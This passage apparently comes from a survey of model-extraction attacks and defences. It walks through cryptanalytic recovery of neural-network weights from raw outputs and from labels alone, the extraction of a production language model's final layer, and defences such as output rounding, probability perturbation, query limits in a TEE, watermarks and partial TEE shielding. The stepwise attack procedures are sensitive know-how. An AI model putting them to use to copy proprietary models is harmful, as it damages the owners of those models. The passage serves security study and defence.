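This leaves two candidates, (6, −3) and (−6, 3), with the same second differences. The attacker knows where the neuron switches but not on which side it is active. For a single neuron, the attacker can determine the sign from the flat side, but a layer of 256 neurons has 2<sup>256</sup> possible combinations of signs, far too many to try.

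A method from 2024 determines which side of a neuron's critical point is the active one without trying every possibility. An active neuron passes changes on to later layers and an inactive one blocks them, so the output tends to change faster on the active side. A single comparison can mislead because other neurons change too, but the majority result over many critical points is usually right.

Once the attacker knows the first layer, including the signs, they can calculate its output for any input and treat that output as the input to the second layer. The same procedure then recovers the second layer and each later layer in turn. But the attacker can't choose a hidden layer's output freely. At a typical point, roughly half of its neurons output zero, so that point gives no information about the weights that connect them to the next layer. The attacker therefore has to combine several points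 to recover one neuron in the next layer.

In 2020, this approach extracted a network with one hidden layer and 100,000 parameters, trained to recognise handwritten digits. It took 2<sup>21.5</sup> queries, about 3 million, and less than an hour of computation. A 2024 result covered a network with eight hidden layers of 256 neurons each, or 1.2 million parameters, but the researchers assumed they already knew the weights except for their signs. In practice, later work could not extract layers beyond the third.

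Liu and colleagues traced the failure to two errors. The collected points sometimes gave too few independent equations, and the attack sometimes treated critical points of later layers as points of the layer under attack. After correcting both, they extracted almost all the weights of networks with eight hidden layers of eight neurons. The relative error was at most 3.6 × 10<sup>−4</sup> on 73% of the input space. These networks are deep but tiny, and the one trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has about 6,800 weights and biases. The attack also needs raw outputs computed with 64-bit precision, which an app that returns only labels would not supply.

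### Recovering weights from labels

When the model returns only labels, the attacker cannot see slopes. The label stays the same on both sides of most critical points and changes only at the decision boundary, where two classes have equal scores. Within each region of the input space, this boundary is flat because the scores are linear there. It folds where it crosses into another region, and the fold shows that a neuron has switched. A point on the fold is called a dual point or an intersection point.

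An attacker who sees only labels can sometimes reproduce all of them without being able to recover all the weights. Suppose the one-neuron network returned "yes" if its output was above 4 and "no" otherwise. Its answer would be "yes" exactly when 2*x*<sub>1</sub> − *x*<sub>2</sub> > 5, so an attacker who located the line 2*x*<sub>1</sub> − *x*<sub>2</sub> = 5 could reproduce every label. The neuron itself switches at the line 2*x*<sub>1</sub> − *x*<sub>2</sub> = 4, but the answer is "no" just to either side of that line, so no number of queries could locate it.

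When the boundary does fold, an attack introduced by Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues (2024), in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*, uses the folds as follows:

1. Take two inputs with different labels and repeatedly halve the distance between them until a point on the decision boundary is known precisely.
2. Find a second boundary point nearby and continue in a straight line through both. The line leaves the boundary where the boundary folds.
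3. Measure the direction perpendicular to the boundary on each side of the fold. To do this, take a tiny step along one input and search for the step along another input that leads back to the boundary. The two steps give the ratio between two components of the perpendicular. Repeat this for all the inputs.
4. Sort the folds by neuron and combine those that belong together.

An example with three inputs shows why one fold is not enough. Suppose the difference between two classes' scores is *x*<sub>3</sub> + max(0, 2*x*<sub>1</sub> − *x*<sub>2</sub> − 4). The perpendicular is (0, 0, 1) on the inactive side and (2, −1, 1) on the active side. Subtracting the first from the second would give the neuron's weights, (2, −1, 0). But labels show only the direction of each perpendicular, not its length, so the attacker doesn't know what multiples to subtract.

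The attacker does know that the fold runs along the direction (1, 2, 0), which is at right angles to both perpendiculars. The neuron's switching plane contains this line but could be tilted around it at any angle. Suppose that elsewhere, where other neurons have switched, the two perpendiculars are (1, 0, 1) and (3, −1, 1). The fold there runs along (1, 2, −1). Only one orientation of the plane contains both fold directions, and its perpendicular is (2, −1, 0), up to scale and sign.

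To find the sign, Carlini and his co-authors start at the fold and walk along the boundary on each side until the boundary folds again because a neuron in a later layer has switched. Later neurons tend to change faster when the target neuron is active, so the walk tends to be shorter on that side. If the shorter walk is on the active side 55% of the time, about 1,000 trials give 99% confidence in the sign.

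According to the paper, presented at the Eurocrypt cryptography conference in 2025, the number of queries and the running time of this attack grow only polynomially with the number of neurons. Earlier label-only attacks took exponential time and handled at most four hidden neurons. The new test network had 832 hidden neurons in four layers and 935,370 parameters. It classified the small photographs in CIFAR-10 with 52% accuracy, which is normal for such a simple network but far below the 99.5% of a stronger architecture. Recovering the weights up to sign took about 16 hours on a 256-core machine, and recovering the signs took about 8.5 more.

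However, the code calculated slopes directly from the victim's weights and assumed that all earlier layers were known perfectly. It also skipped sorting the folds, which would have taken weeks. The experiment therefore tested parts of the method on a network of nearly a million parameters, but did not show that queries alone could extract the network.

### The objection about neurons that rarely switch

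The polynomial bound assumes that an attacker can find folds for every neuron in a reasonable number of queries. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025) argued in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* that deep networks violate this assumption. Some neurons are active for practically every input, and a neuron that never switches causes no fold.

The researchers trained networks with 20 layers of 256 neurons on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing pictures, reaching 94.7% and 84.8% accuracy respectively. In each layer, they looked for the neuron that was least often active on random inputs and the one that was least often inactive. The probabilities of these rare states fell roughly exponentially with depth.

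They then collected a million folds and found that a neuron's share of them was proportional to 2*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability that the neuron is active. This is the chance that two random inputs put the neuron in different states. For a neuron that is inactive on one input in a billion, that chance is about two in a billion, so an attacker might have to collect hundreds of millions of folds to find one that belongs to it.

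An attacker can safely ignore these neurons only if they are always inactive, because they then output zero. A neuron that is always active affects every later layer, and without it the equations for the next layer no longer fit exactly. When Ito and his co-authors left out one such neuron in the ninth layer and tried to recover the tenth, collecting more folds reduced the error at first, but the error then levelled off above zero.

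The same paper offers a way around the obstacle. Let *u* be the output of the previous layer. A neuron that is always active outputs *p*·*u* + *c*, where *p* now stands for its weights. If a neuron in the next layer gives this output the weight *r*, it receives

*r*(*p*·*u* + *c*) = (*rp*)·*u* + *rc*.

The next neuron receives the same input from an always-active neuron as it would from a direct connection to the previous layer with weights *rp*. The attacker can recover *rp* from the next neuron's folds and build the always-active neuron into the surrogate without a ReLU. If there are several such neurons, the attacker can recover only mixtures of their weights from the folds, but enough mixtures can replace the original weights in calculating the output.

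In tests on networks with 64, 128 and 256 neurons per layer, the method handled 1, 2 and 13 always-active neurons respectively, with an angular error of about 10<sup>−8</sup>. The surrogate is correct as long as the neurons stay in their usual states. If 20 neurons each leave their usual state on at most one input in a million, the surrogate is correct on at least 99.998% of inputs.

The objection is therefore strong against recovering the original weights exactly, because an attacker who never observes a switch can't determine where it happens. It is weaker against copying the model's behaviour, since inputs that almost never occur have little effect on a copy's usefulness. The exponential growth was also measured on trained networks with random inputs, and a better search might find rare switches sooner. Ito and his co-authors call both their own attack and the Eurocrypt attack entirely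 theoretical, because both assume that the attacker can locate folds without numerical error.

### Working attacks in 2026

Work published from August to October 2026 addressed several of the practical gaps. In August, Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks*, introduced two much faster methods for sorting folds by neuron. One compares two folds using only the four perpendiculars beside them, which span at most three dimensions if the folds belong to the same neuron. The other makes a rough estimate of the neuron's weights from each fold and checks whether two estimates are nearly parallel. Sorting 2,000 folds took about a minute, compared with 847 hours for the original method.

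With only labels from a network with four hidden layers of 64 neurons, they recovered the weights of the first two layers up to sign, along with 26 of the 64 neurons in the third. The second layer took 1.8 billion queries and 4.2 hours. On the CIFAR-10 network from the Eurocrypt paper, they recovered the first layer and 238 of the 256 neurons in the second, again up to sign. But they still calculated slopes from the victim's weights to find the folds.

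In September, *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2026) removed the need for long walks along the boundary. On the active side of a fold, the perpendicular includes an extra contribution from the neuron's own weights. In the three-input example, the cosine of the angle between the weights and the perpendicular is 0 on the inactive side of the first fold and 0.91 on the active side. In a real network the cosine varies from fold to fold, and it varies more on the active side. The attacker can calculate the cosine from folds already collected, so finding the signs takes no further queries.

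The test used a network with five hidden layers of 128 neurons, and 50 folds per neuron. The new method found the right sign for 506 of 510 neurons, while the boundary walk found it for 337. Both methods received exact folds and exact earlier layers.

Their complete attack used only labels and worked on smaller networks. It had to discard false weights, which arise when folds from a later layer happen to fit a single plane. The attack checks a candidate by predicting where else the neuron should switch and testing whether the boundary folds there. The table compares these runs with Chen and colleagues' attack on the convolutional layers of LeNet-5, a classic small image classifier. Convolutional layers apply the same few weights at every position in the image.

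| Victim | Weights and biases | Queries | Time at 1,000 queries per second | Accuracy of the copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four hidden layers of 16 neurons (Ito and colleagues) | 13,546 | 5.3 billion | 62 days | Same label on 98.5% (MNIST) and 100% (Fashion-MNIST) of test inputs |
| Six hidden layers of 16 neurons (Ito and colleagues) | 14,090 | 106 billion | 3.3 years | Same label on 99.9% (MNIST) and 99.7% (Fashion-MNIST) of test inputs |
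| Convolutional layers of LeNet-5 (Chen and colleagues) | About 2,600 | 2.1 billion | 24 days | Largest weight error about 10<sup>−11</sup> |

The rate of 1,000 queries per second is only an illustration, and a device could run networks this small much faster. Nearly all the queries in the first two rows were used to collect folds, at about 265,000 queries per fold. The researchers collected 20,000 folds for the shallower networks and 400,000 for the deeper ones, which explains the twentyfold difference in the number of queries. Since they chose these numbers in advance, the difference doesn't show how fast the number of queries needed grows with depth.

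The copies in those two rows are very accurate. Each recovered hidden neuron's weights, scaled to length 1, were within 9.34 × 10<sup>−6</sup> of the true ones. The attack left out neurons that were active on at most 1% of inputs. The test inputs were random noise, so the copies' agreement with the original networks could differ on pictures of digits or clothes. None of the networks contained an always-active neuron, so these runs do not settle the objection from 2025.

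Carlini and his co-authors have since added a complete label-only attack to their paper. Its target has three hidden layers of 32 neurons, with weights constructed by hand instead of trained. The weight vectors in each hidden layer are at right angles to one another, and every neuron is active about half the time. Ito and colleagues point out that both properties make the signs much easier to find than in a trained network.

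All of these attacks assume that the attacker knows the number, type and size of the layers. Liu, Ma and colleagues showed how to drop this assumption for convolutional layers. A neuron in such a layer takes input from only a small patch of the image, so most of its recovered weights are zero. The shape of the non-zero patch gives the size of the filter, and the distance between patches gives how far the filter moves at each step. With few extra queries, they identified the architecture of every model they tested, from raw outputs as well as from labels.

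In October, Biswas and colleagues combined the two approaches. They recovered as many weight directions as they could, fixed these in a surrogate and trained the rest on the victim's labels. The surrogates for two CIFAR-10 victims matched their victims' labels on 56.40% and 58.29% of inputs. They did better than surrogates trained on labels alone, but the extraction stage had access to the victim's slopes, hidden values and parameters. Even with this access, the extraction recovered no neurons in the deepest hidden layer of the largest artificial ReLU network.

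### Models of practical size

Surrogate training works on complete commercial models, as the image-analysis service and the distilled language models show. Exact extraction from labels alone has succeeded only on networks with about 14,000 parameters, and the language model Llama-3-8B has more than half a million times as many. Extractions of larger networks depended on information from inside the victim model.

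The exact attacks need sharp switches between active and inactive neurons, but most current language models use smooth functions in place of ReLU, and their attention layers are not piecewise linear. The attacks also assume that the victim model accepts any real numbers as input and calculates with high precision. A phone model with 8-bit weights and activations rounds its intermediate values, which makes small changes in slope hard to measure.

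*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), by Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, showed that queries can recover exact information from commercial language models. The attack extracted the final layer of two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20. That layer turns a hidden vector of *h* numbers into a score for each of tens of thousands of tokens, so the lists of scores for different prompts span only *h* dimensions. Collecting more than *h* lists reveals *h*, which was 1,024 for ada and 2,048 for babbage. It also gives the layer's weights up to multiplication by an unknown *h* by *h* matrix. The attack needs numerical scores and does not recover any earlier layers.

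## Limiting queries and altering answers

Obfuscation leaves a model's answers unchanged, so query attacks work as well against an obfuscated model as against an ordinary one. To make black-box stealing harder, the provider has to make each answer less useful, give fewer answers, or train a network that is harder to copy from its answers. Researchers designed most of these defences for cloud services, and some work less well on a device that the provider cannot observe.

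### Returning only labels

The simplest defence is to return only the predicted class and withhold the probabilities. Honest users then lose the model's confidence scores, which an app might need to decide when to ask for a second photograph or refer a doubtful case to a person.

Researchers used to regard label-only output as a defence against exact extraction. Attacks that work from labels alone have since appeared, but they need many more queries. Liu and colleagues extracted a small network with two convolutional layers from its raw outputs with about 1.5 million queries. With labels only, Chen and colleagues needed 342 million, about 230 times as many, to recover the convolutional layers of a network of the same design. For the convolutional layers of LeNet-5, the number rose from 164 million with raw outputs to 2.1 billion with labels only.

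### Altering the probabilities

A provider can also keep returning probabilities but falsify them. *ADS-C* (Ullah and Khojasteh, 2026) describes a defence that does this without ever changing the label. The provider keeps a small model that stands in for the attacker's surrogate. For each query, it estimates how much worse the surrogate would become if it gave class *k* a slightly higher probability, and this harm is *Δ*<sub>k</sub>. The provider then multiplies each true probability *p*<sub>k</sub> by exp(*λΔ*<sub>k</sub>) and rescales the results to add up to 1. It sets the strength *λ* as high as possible for that input without changing the top class.

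Suppose the true answer is 60% cat, 30% lynx and 10% dog, and the three multipliers are 1, 1/3 and 5. The defended model returns 50% cat, 8% lynx and 42% dog. The label is still "cat", but a surrogate trained on this answer learns that the animal looks like a dog.

Surrogates trained on such answers lost 17.4 percentage points of accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and 29.6 points on CIFAR-10. The victim's accuracy did not change. An older version without the limit on *λ* reduced the victim's accuracy more than the surrogate's. At one setting on CIFAR-100, the victim lost 12.2 points and the surrogate lost 5.9.

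The attacker's best response is to ignore the probabilities and train on the labels. In the same tests, surrogates trained on labels were 17.1 and 29.7 points more accurate than those trained on the altered probabilities, which recovers almost all the accuracy lost to the defence. The true probabilities had therefore helped the attacker little more than the labels did. Well-trained classifiers are often so confident that the probabilities of the other classes add little information; on CIFAR-10, the median probability of the top class was above 0.99999. At most, the defence forces an attacker to rely on labels, and it misleads honest users who rely on the probabilities.

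An attacker can learn to invert simpler kinds of noise if the provider always applies the same formula, or average the noise away if it is random. For example, the smoothing attack described in *Neural Honeytrace* (2025) averages out noise by querying the model with several slightly altered versions of each input.

When the model returns only labels, the company can add noise only by returning wrong labels. *On Stealing Graph Neural Network Models* (2025) tested a defence that changed 10% of the labels at random and found that its attack was still difficult to stop. If the defence changes each of a two-class model's answers independently, an attacker who asks five times and takes the majority cuts the error rate from 10% to under 1%, while an honest user who asks once still gets a wrong answer 10% of the time. The company can prevent this by always giving the same answer to the same input,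 but the attacker can then vary the input slightly.

### Rounding the output

Exact attacks measure tiny changes in raw outputs, so rounding the outputs seems an easy way to stop them. Noman, Vukelic and Jasuja tested this on small ReLU networks in *Output Rounding Is Not a Free Defense Against Cryptanalytic Neural Network Extraction*. The original 2020 attack succeeded on eight of nine networks with 64-bit outputs and on none with 32-bit outputs. Rounding to 32 bits changed the outputs by only about one part in ten billion, too little for any user to notice.

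They then adapted the attack by taking large steps instead of tiny ones. The one-neuron network from the previous section shows why this works. Its output rises by 6 for each unit of *x*<sub>1</sub> above 2. If the model rounds to the nearest 0.1, a step of 0.001 usually produces no visible change. But between *x*<sub>1</sub> = 3 and *x*<sub>1</sub> = 5 the output rises by 12, and rounding can distort this difference by at most 0.1, so the attacker knows the slope to within 0.05. The step can be any length, provided no neuron switches along the way.

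With rounding to 20 bits, the adapted attack succeeded on all six networks that had one hidden layer. It succeeded on five at 18 bits, one at 16 bits and none below that. The standard for success was lenient, since a copy counted as useful if its average error was less than half the average size of the victim's output. Noman and colleagues conclude that rounding to 8 bits is safe, with an output error of about 0.1%.

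Their own preliminary test on a network with two hidden layers contradicts this advice. The copy's error was about 11% at 8 bits, no worse than at 32 bits. The attack failed only at 4 bits, where rounding alone distorts the output by a few per cent. The test covered only one small network, but it shows that 8 bits does not protect every network.

### Train to Defend

Kurian and Aysu (2025), in *Train to Defend*, left the answers alone and changed the network. Exact extraction recovers one neuron at a time, so it has to tell the neurons of a layer apart. Their method trains the neurons to have similar weights by adding a penalty to the usual loss:

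loss = task loss + *λ* Σ ‖*w*<sub>i</sub> − *w*<sub>j</sub>‖²,

where *w*<sub>i</sub> and *w*<sub>j</sub> are the weights of two neurons in the same layer and *λ* now sets the strength of the penalty. The idea was that similar neurons would switch together, so the attacker would measure a mixture of their weights. Protecting the first layer would be enough, because the attack needs that layer to calculate the inputs to the next. The trained network runs exactly as fast as before.

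The researchers tested 13 network configurations that an existing attack could extract from raw outputs in 14 minutes to 4 hours. After training with the penalty, the attack failed to extract any of them within 48 hours, and accuracy on handwritten digits changed by less than 1%. "We know this mechanism works," Kurian said in the announcement from their university, NC State (2025), while Aysu expected attackers to find a way around it eventually. The researchers acknowledge in the paper that the defence does not improve theoretical security and only makes the search harder in practice.

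Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction*, showed that the protection worked because of a flaw in the old attack. Two neurons with similar weights still switch at slightly different inputs, so a small enough step makes only one of them switch. They tried about 1.6 million steps of length 10<sup>−4.5</sup> around critical points in six protected networks, and none made two first-layer neurons switch.

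The old attack failed later, when it sorted its measurements by neuron. It compared ratios of weights and assigned two measurements to the same neuron if about ten of the 784 ratios agreed. In a network trained to make its neurons similar, different neurons often pass this test, and one false match is enough to merge two groups of measurements. In the protected network with 64 neurons per layer, the attack made 50,074 false matches involving all 64 neurons, compared with none in the unprotected version.

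The new attack, SimBreak, compares all the weights at once. It finds the single factor that best scales one measurement to fit the other, and accepts the match only if the remaining difference is tiny and the same factor also fits the bias. For example, a rule that needed only two weights to agree would merge two neurons with weights (1, 2, 3) and (1, 2, 3.3). The best scaling factor leaves a difference of about 4.5%, far more than measurement error would explain, so SimBreak keeps them separate.

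With this one change, recovery of the first layer's weights, up to scale and sign, rose from 0% to 100% in all six networks. The largest relative error was about 2 × 10<sup>−7</sup>. Wu and his co-authors did not go on to recover the signs or the later layers. The signs are probably a minor obstacle here, because a method from Ito and colleagues can determine them all in a first layer that has fewer neurons than inputs, unless one neuron's weights are a combination of the others'.

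Making the neurons completely identical would not fix the defence. Neurons with the same weights and bias always produce the same output, so a copy can replace them with one neuron and still give the same answers. The penalty also does not address an attacker who trains a surrogate on the victim's answers.

### Detecting suspicious queries

Exact extraction needs unusual inputs, such as long series of points that differ only in their last decimal places. A provider can look for these inputs, and *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) describes a defence that deliberately gives wrong answers when an input is unlike the model's normal data. *ADAGE* (2025), a defence for networks that process graphs, records which regions of the data a customer's queries have covered and falsifies answers more often as the number of regions grows.

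An attacker can train a surrogate on ordinary inputs, which give the provider nothing unusual to detect. Ullah and Khojasteh also point out that attackers can evade monitoring by spreading their queries over many accounts. Meanwhile, an honest customer with unusual pictures may receive wrong answers without knowing it.

*Let Them Steal* (2026) mentions another option, proof of work, which makes the customer's computer do extra calculation for each answer. The answers stay correct, but on a phone every honest user would wait longer and use more battery.

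### Unlimited queries on a device

A cloud provider can charge for queries, monitor them and close accounts. The owner of a device can disconnect it from the internet and query the model continuously without the provider knowing, paying only for electricity. Any code that rounds answers, detects stealing or limits queries therefore has to run inside the TEE, because the owner could remove it from an ordinary app.

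A device that answers ten queries a second can answer 864,000 a day. At that rate, an attacker would need about 83 minutes to label 50,000 pictures for training a surrogate model. Exact extraction takes longer, especially when the device returns only labels.

| Victim and type of answer | Queries | Time on one device |
|---|---|---|
| Unprotected fully connected networks, raw outputs (Kurian and Aysu) | 655,000 to 12 million | 18 hours to 14 days |
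| Small convolutional network, raw outputs (Liu and colleagues) | 1.5 million | 1.7 days |
| Convolutional layers of the same design, labels (Chen and colleagues) | 342 million | 1.1 years |
| Convolutional layers of LeNet-5, labels (Chen and colleagues) | 2.1 billion | 6.6 years |
| Four hidden layers of 16 neurons, labels (Ito and colleagues) | 5.3 billion | 17 years |
| Six hidden layers of 16 neurons, labels (Ito and colleagues) | 106 billion | 335 years |

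Networks this small can run much faster than ten times a second, and an attacker can buy more devices. A hundred phones would cut the 17 years to about two months. The long times protect the model only if something enforces the rate on each device.

### A query counter inside the TEE

A counter in the TEE has to store the number of answers given, the limit and, for a daily limit, the time when the current day began. For each query, the TEE would:

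1. read the stored count and check that it is genuine;
2. refuse to answer if the count has reached the limit;
3. otherwise add one and save the new count;
4. release the answer.

The TEE must save the count before it releases the answer. Otherwise, the owner could read the answer and cut the power before the count changed.

The harder problem is that the phone's owner can restore an old query count. If the TEE keeps its data as an encrypted file in the phone's ordinary storage, the owner can save that file when the count is 10, make 1,000 queries and put the old file back, so that the TEE reads 10 again. Encryption and signatures do not prevent this, because the old file is genuine. The TEE needs storage that rejects old data, such as a hardware counter that can only go up. Many phones have a small replay-protected area in their flash memory that can do this.

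Flash memory also wears out with repeated writing, and 864,000 writes a day would be far too many. The TEE could reserve answers in blocks of 1,000, saving the higher count in advance and tracking each answer in its working memory. That takes 864 writes a day, and the user loses at most 999 unused answers in a power cut. A daily limit also needs a clock that the owner cannot set forward. A lifetime limit avoids this, but an honest customer's model would eventually stop working.

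Choosing the limit is difficult because heavy users and attackers can need similar numbers of answers. Suppose an app analyses ten camera frames a second and some customers use it for an hour a day. The daily limit must then be at least 36,000 answers. At that limit, the label-only attack on the network with four hidden layers would take about 400 years on one device, and the raw-output attack on the small convolutional network would take 41 days. But an attacker could collect 50,000 labels for a surrogate by the second day. The limit is therefore useful against exact extraction from labels but weak against surrogate training, unless the app's honest users need very few answers.

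### Proving that a copy exists

A watermark gives the company evidence that its model has been copied, but does not prevent the copying. The company can train its model to give chosen, unusual answers to a secret set of inputs. A surrogate trained on the model's answers may give the same unusual answers, so the company can test a suspected copy by sending it the secret inputs.

Suppose there are 20 secret inputs and an unrelated model has a 10% chance of giving the chosen answer to each. The chance that it matches at least 15 of them is about one in 100 billion, so 15 matches would be strong evidence of copying. But a surrogate might match far fewer if none of its training queries were close to the secret inputs. An exact copy would reproduce the whole watermark, though whoever holds the copy could try to remove the watermark by further training.

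Unlike a detector, a watermark of this kind works even if the provider never sees the original queries, so it suits a model on an offline device. But the provider has to find the copy and be able to query it. That could happen if a competitor sells the copy in an app, but may never happen if the competitor uses it only on internal servers.

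## Partly shielded models measured against the black-box level

Changing or limiting the model's answers lowers the black-box level. To hold the device's owner to that level without running the whole model in the TEE, a company can keep some layers or weights in the TEE and leave the rest on the accelerator, where the owner can read them. This is fast, but it protects the model only if the readable part is of little use to a thief.

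### Four choices of what to shield

Four schemes illustrate the main choices:

- DarkneTZ (2020) shields deep layers, the ones nearest the output. Its designers had found that these layers reveal the most about which examples were in the training data.
- Serdab (2020) shields shallow layers, the ones nearest the input. After a few layers, the intermediate values no longer resemble the input.
- Magnitude (2022) shields the weights furthest from zero, wherever they are in the network, because adding noise to a few weights can ruin a model's accuracy.
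- SOTER (2022) shields randomly chosen intermediate layers and multiplies the weights of the others by a secret number.

Not all of these schemes were designed to prevent model theft. *TEESlice* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) lists what each one was originally meant to protect and which attacks its designers tried. Magnitude and SOTER were tested against model stealing on customers' devices. DarkneTZ was tested against membership inference, in which an attacker works out whether a particular example was in the training data. Serdab was meant to hide a user's input from a cloud server, so a poor result against theft does not mean that it failed at its original purpose.

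### The 2023 benchmark

Zhang and colleagues tested all four schemes in 2023 with the same kind of attack, and several later papers measure their results in a similar way. The attack has four steps:

1. Work out the victim's architecture from the exposed part and the model's answers, and download a public base model with the same or an equivalent architecture.
2. Copy every exposed weight of the victim into the same position in the public base model. Where the victim's weights are in the TEE, keep the public ones.
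3. Query the victim and record the labels, using fewer queries than 1% of the number of training examples.
4. Train the combined model on these labels to obtain the surrogate.

The researchers compared the results with two baselines. With no protection, the attacker takes the whole victim model without any training. With the whole model in the TEE, the attacker skips step 2 and trains the public base model on the labels alone. The accuracy of the resulting surrogate is the measured black-box level.

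The main experiment covered 12 cases: three image classifiers (AlexNet, ResNet18 and VGG16), each trained on four datasets. CIFAR-10 and STL-10 contain photographs in ten classes, CIFAR-100 has 100 classes, and UTKFace contains faces that the model sorts into four racial groups. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 each have 50,000 training images, so the attacker had fewer than 500 labelled images for each. For UTKFace, the limit was 198.

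Relative accuracy is a surrogate's accuracy divided by the black-box level, which is the accuracy of a surrogate built with only black-box access. For ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, the black-box surrogate classified 19.88% of test images correctly. The surrogate built from DarkneTZ's exposed layers reached 87.55%, a relative accuracy of 87.55 / 19.88 = 4.40. Taking the unprotected model gave an accuracy of 95.91%, a relative accuracy of 4.82.

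DarkneTZ kept only the last layer in the TEE, Serdab the first four layers, Magnitude the largest 1% of weights, and SOTER a random 20% of layers. The benchmark also included ShadowNet, which disguises the weights of convolutional layers instead of hiding some of them. The 20-case averages come from Li and colleagues, who added two larger classifiers, ResNet34 and VGG19. The last column applies the five-point margin from the extraction game to the 12 original cases.

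| Protection | Relative accuracy, 12 cases | Relative accuracy, 20 cases | Surrogate within five points of the victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.28 | 4.57 | 12 of 12 |
| DarkneTZ | 3.92 | 4.27 | 5 of 12 |
| Serdab | 4.03 | 4.10 | 7 of 12 |
| Magnitude | 3.91 | 3.85 | 4 of 12 |
| SOTER | 3.76 | 4.20 | 4 of 12 |
| ShadowNet | 4.28 | 4.56 | 10 of 12 |
| Whole model in the TEE | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 of 12 |

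On average, every scheme left the attacker much closer to having the whole model than to having only queries. DarkneTZ shows why, since the attacker can read every parameter outside the last layer, which holds 5,130 of the roughly 11 million parameters in a ten-class ResNet18. The exposed layers already turn a picture into features that separate the company's classes, and a few hundred labels are enough to learn a good substitute for the missing final weighting of those features.

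How the schemes rank is less certain than that they fail. SOTER has the lowest average over 12 cases, but Magnitude and Serdab both do better than SOTER over 20 cases.

DarkneTZ also gave little protection against membership inference, the attack it was designed to stop. Random guessing is right half the time in this test. The attack was 1.28 times as accurate as guessing against DarkneTZ and 1.39 times as accurate against the unprotected model.

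A good surrogate can also help an attacker fool the original model. For ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, images altered to mislead the DarkneTZ surrogate also misled the original model 100% of the time, compared with 9% for images made with the black-box surrogate.

### No safe share of the model

An obvious response is to put more of the model in the TEE. Zhang and colleagues looked for the cheapest setting *C* that would satisfy

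|risk(*C*) − risk<sub>black-box</sub>| < *Δ*,

where the risk is the surrogate's accuracy, *Δ* is the difference that the company will tolerate, and the cost is the share of the model's arithmetic that the TEE has to do. They attacked each model again at a range of settings. The table summarises the smallest shares that brought theft down to the black-box level in the 12 cases.

| What the TEE shields | Lowest share needed | Average share needed | Cases that needed the whole model |
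|---|---|---|---|
| Deep layers | 37% | 82% | 8 |
| Shallow layers | 39% | 95% | 11 |
| Large weights | 61% | 91% | 6 |
| Random intermediate layers | 61% | 95% | 10 |

The share of the arithmetic that had to run in the TEE varied with the dataset, even for a single architecture. When the TEE shielded AlexNet's deep layers, 39% was enough on STL-10 and UTKFace, but CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 required all of it. In the additional tests on ResNet34, where the TEE shielded the large weights, 5% of the arithmetic was enough on UTKFace, but STL-10 required 100%. The researchers found no rule that would predict the share, so a company would have to find it by attacking its own model at one setting after another.

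The average shares also save little time. Under the benchmark's assumptions, a TEE takes about 30 times as long as a graphics processor to do the same arithmetic. A model with 82% of its arithmetic in the TEE therefore takes 0.18 + 0.82 × 30 ≈ 25 times as long as on the graphics processor alone, not counting data transfer. Running everything in the TEE would take 30 times as long.

### TEESlice: training the private part separately

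Zhang and colleagues blame the order of steps in these schemes, because in all of them a company fine-tunes the model before deciding which parts to hide. Fine-tuning on private data changes the weights in every layer, so any layer outside the TEE contains some of what the company wanted to protect.

Their own system, TEESlice, reverses the order. The company decides which part will be public before it trains on any private data:

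1. Take a public base model and freeze its weights.
2. Add small private layers, called slices, that run alongside it. A slice takes the output of one layer of the base model and contributes to the input of a later one. It is 18 times smaller than the layer it accompanies.
3. Train the slices on the private data. Each slice has a multiplier that controls how strongly it affects the result, and training penalises complexity as well as errors.
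4. Remove the slices with the smallest multipliers and train the rest again. Keep doing this while the accuracy stays above 99% of the original model's. If the original is 90% accurate, for example, the limit is 89.1%.

On the device, the TEE runs the slices and the base model's non-linear steps, such as ReLU. The accelerator multiplies by the frozen public weights, which need no disguise because the attacker already has them.

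The inputs to the accelerator do need a mask, because they depend on the private slices. The TEE turns each value into an 8-bit integer *h* and sends (*h* + *r*) mod *p*, where *p* is a large prime and *r* is a random, single-use mask. If *r* is equally likely to be any integer from 0 to *p* − 1, so is the masked value, whatever *h* was. The company or the TEE calculates *r*'s effect on the product beforehand, so the TEE can subtract it quickly.

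TEESlice cannot protect a finished model without changing it, so the company has to replace the model with a different network that does the same task. In the experiments, the public part of the replacement was always ResNet18, even when the original model was an AlexNet or a VGG16. The replacements for ResNet18 and VGG16 lost less than half a percentage point of accuracy on average, and those for AlexNet were usually more accurate than the originals. The largest loss in the main experiment was 3.15 points, for ResNet18 on CIFAR-100.

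The TEE did 4.95% of the arithmetic on average. On a desktop computer with an Intel TEE and a graphics processor, TEESlice processed 41 to 86 images a second, compared with 1.6 to 7.7 when the original models ran entirely in the TEE and 103 to 495 when they ran without protection. On average, TEESlice was 18 times as fast as full shielding, but it was 1.4 to 12 times slower than no protection. The graphics processor accounted for less than 3% of the running time. Most of the rest was spent running the slices and moving data in and out of the TEE.

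These speed tests left out the overhead of supplying masks. Reviewers of the paper worried that a heavily used device would run out of prepared masks. Zhang and his co-authors replied that the device could request a new batch from the vendor when fewer than 5% remained, but this would require a connection.

### Whether 1.23 counts as equal to full shielding

TEESlice's relative accuracy averaged 1.23 across the 12 cases and ranged from 0.71 to 2.11. On average, the surrogates classified 29.1% of test images correctly, compared with 24.3% at the black-box level. Zhang and colleagues conclude that TEESlice is as secure as putting the whole model in the TEE.

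To support their conclusion, the researchers repeated the attack on CIFAR-100 with between 50 and 30,000 queries and found no significant difference from full shielding (*p* = 0.81). But this result does not establish that there is no difference. TEESlice also did best on CIFAR-100, with a ratio below 1.00 for all three models. Applying the same statistical test to the 20 pairs of accuracies in the extended version gives a *p*-value of about 0.01. This figure is rough because the pairs share datasets, but chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap.

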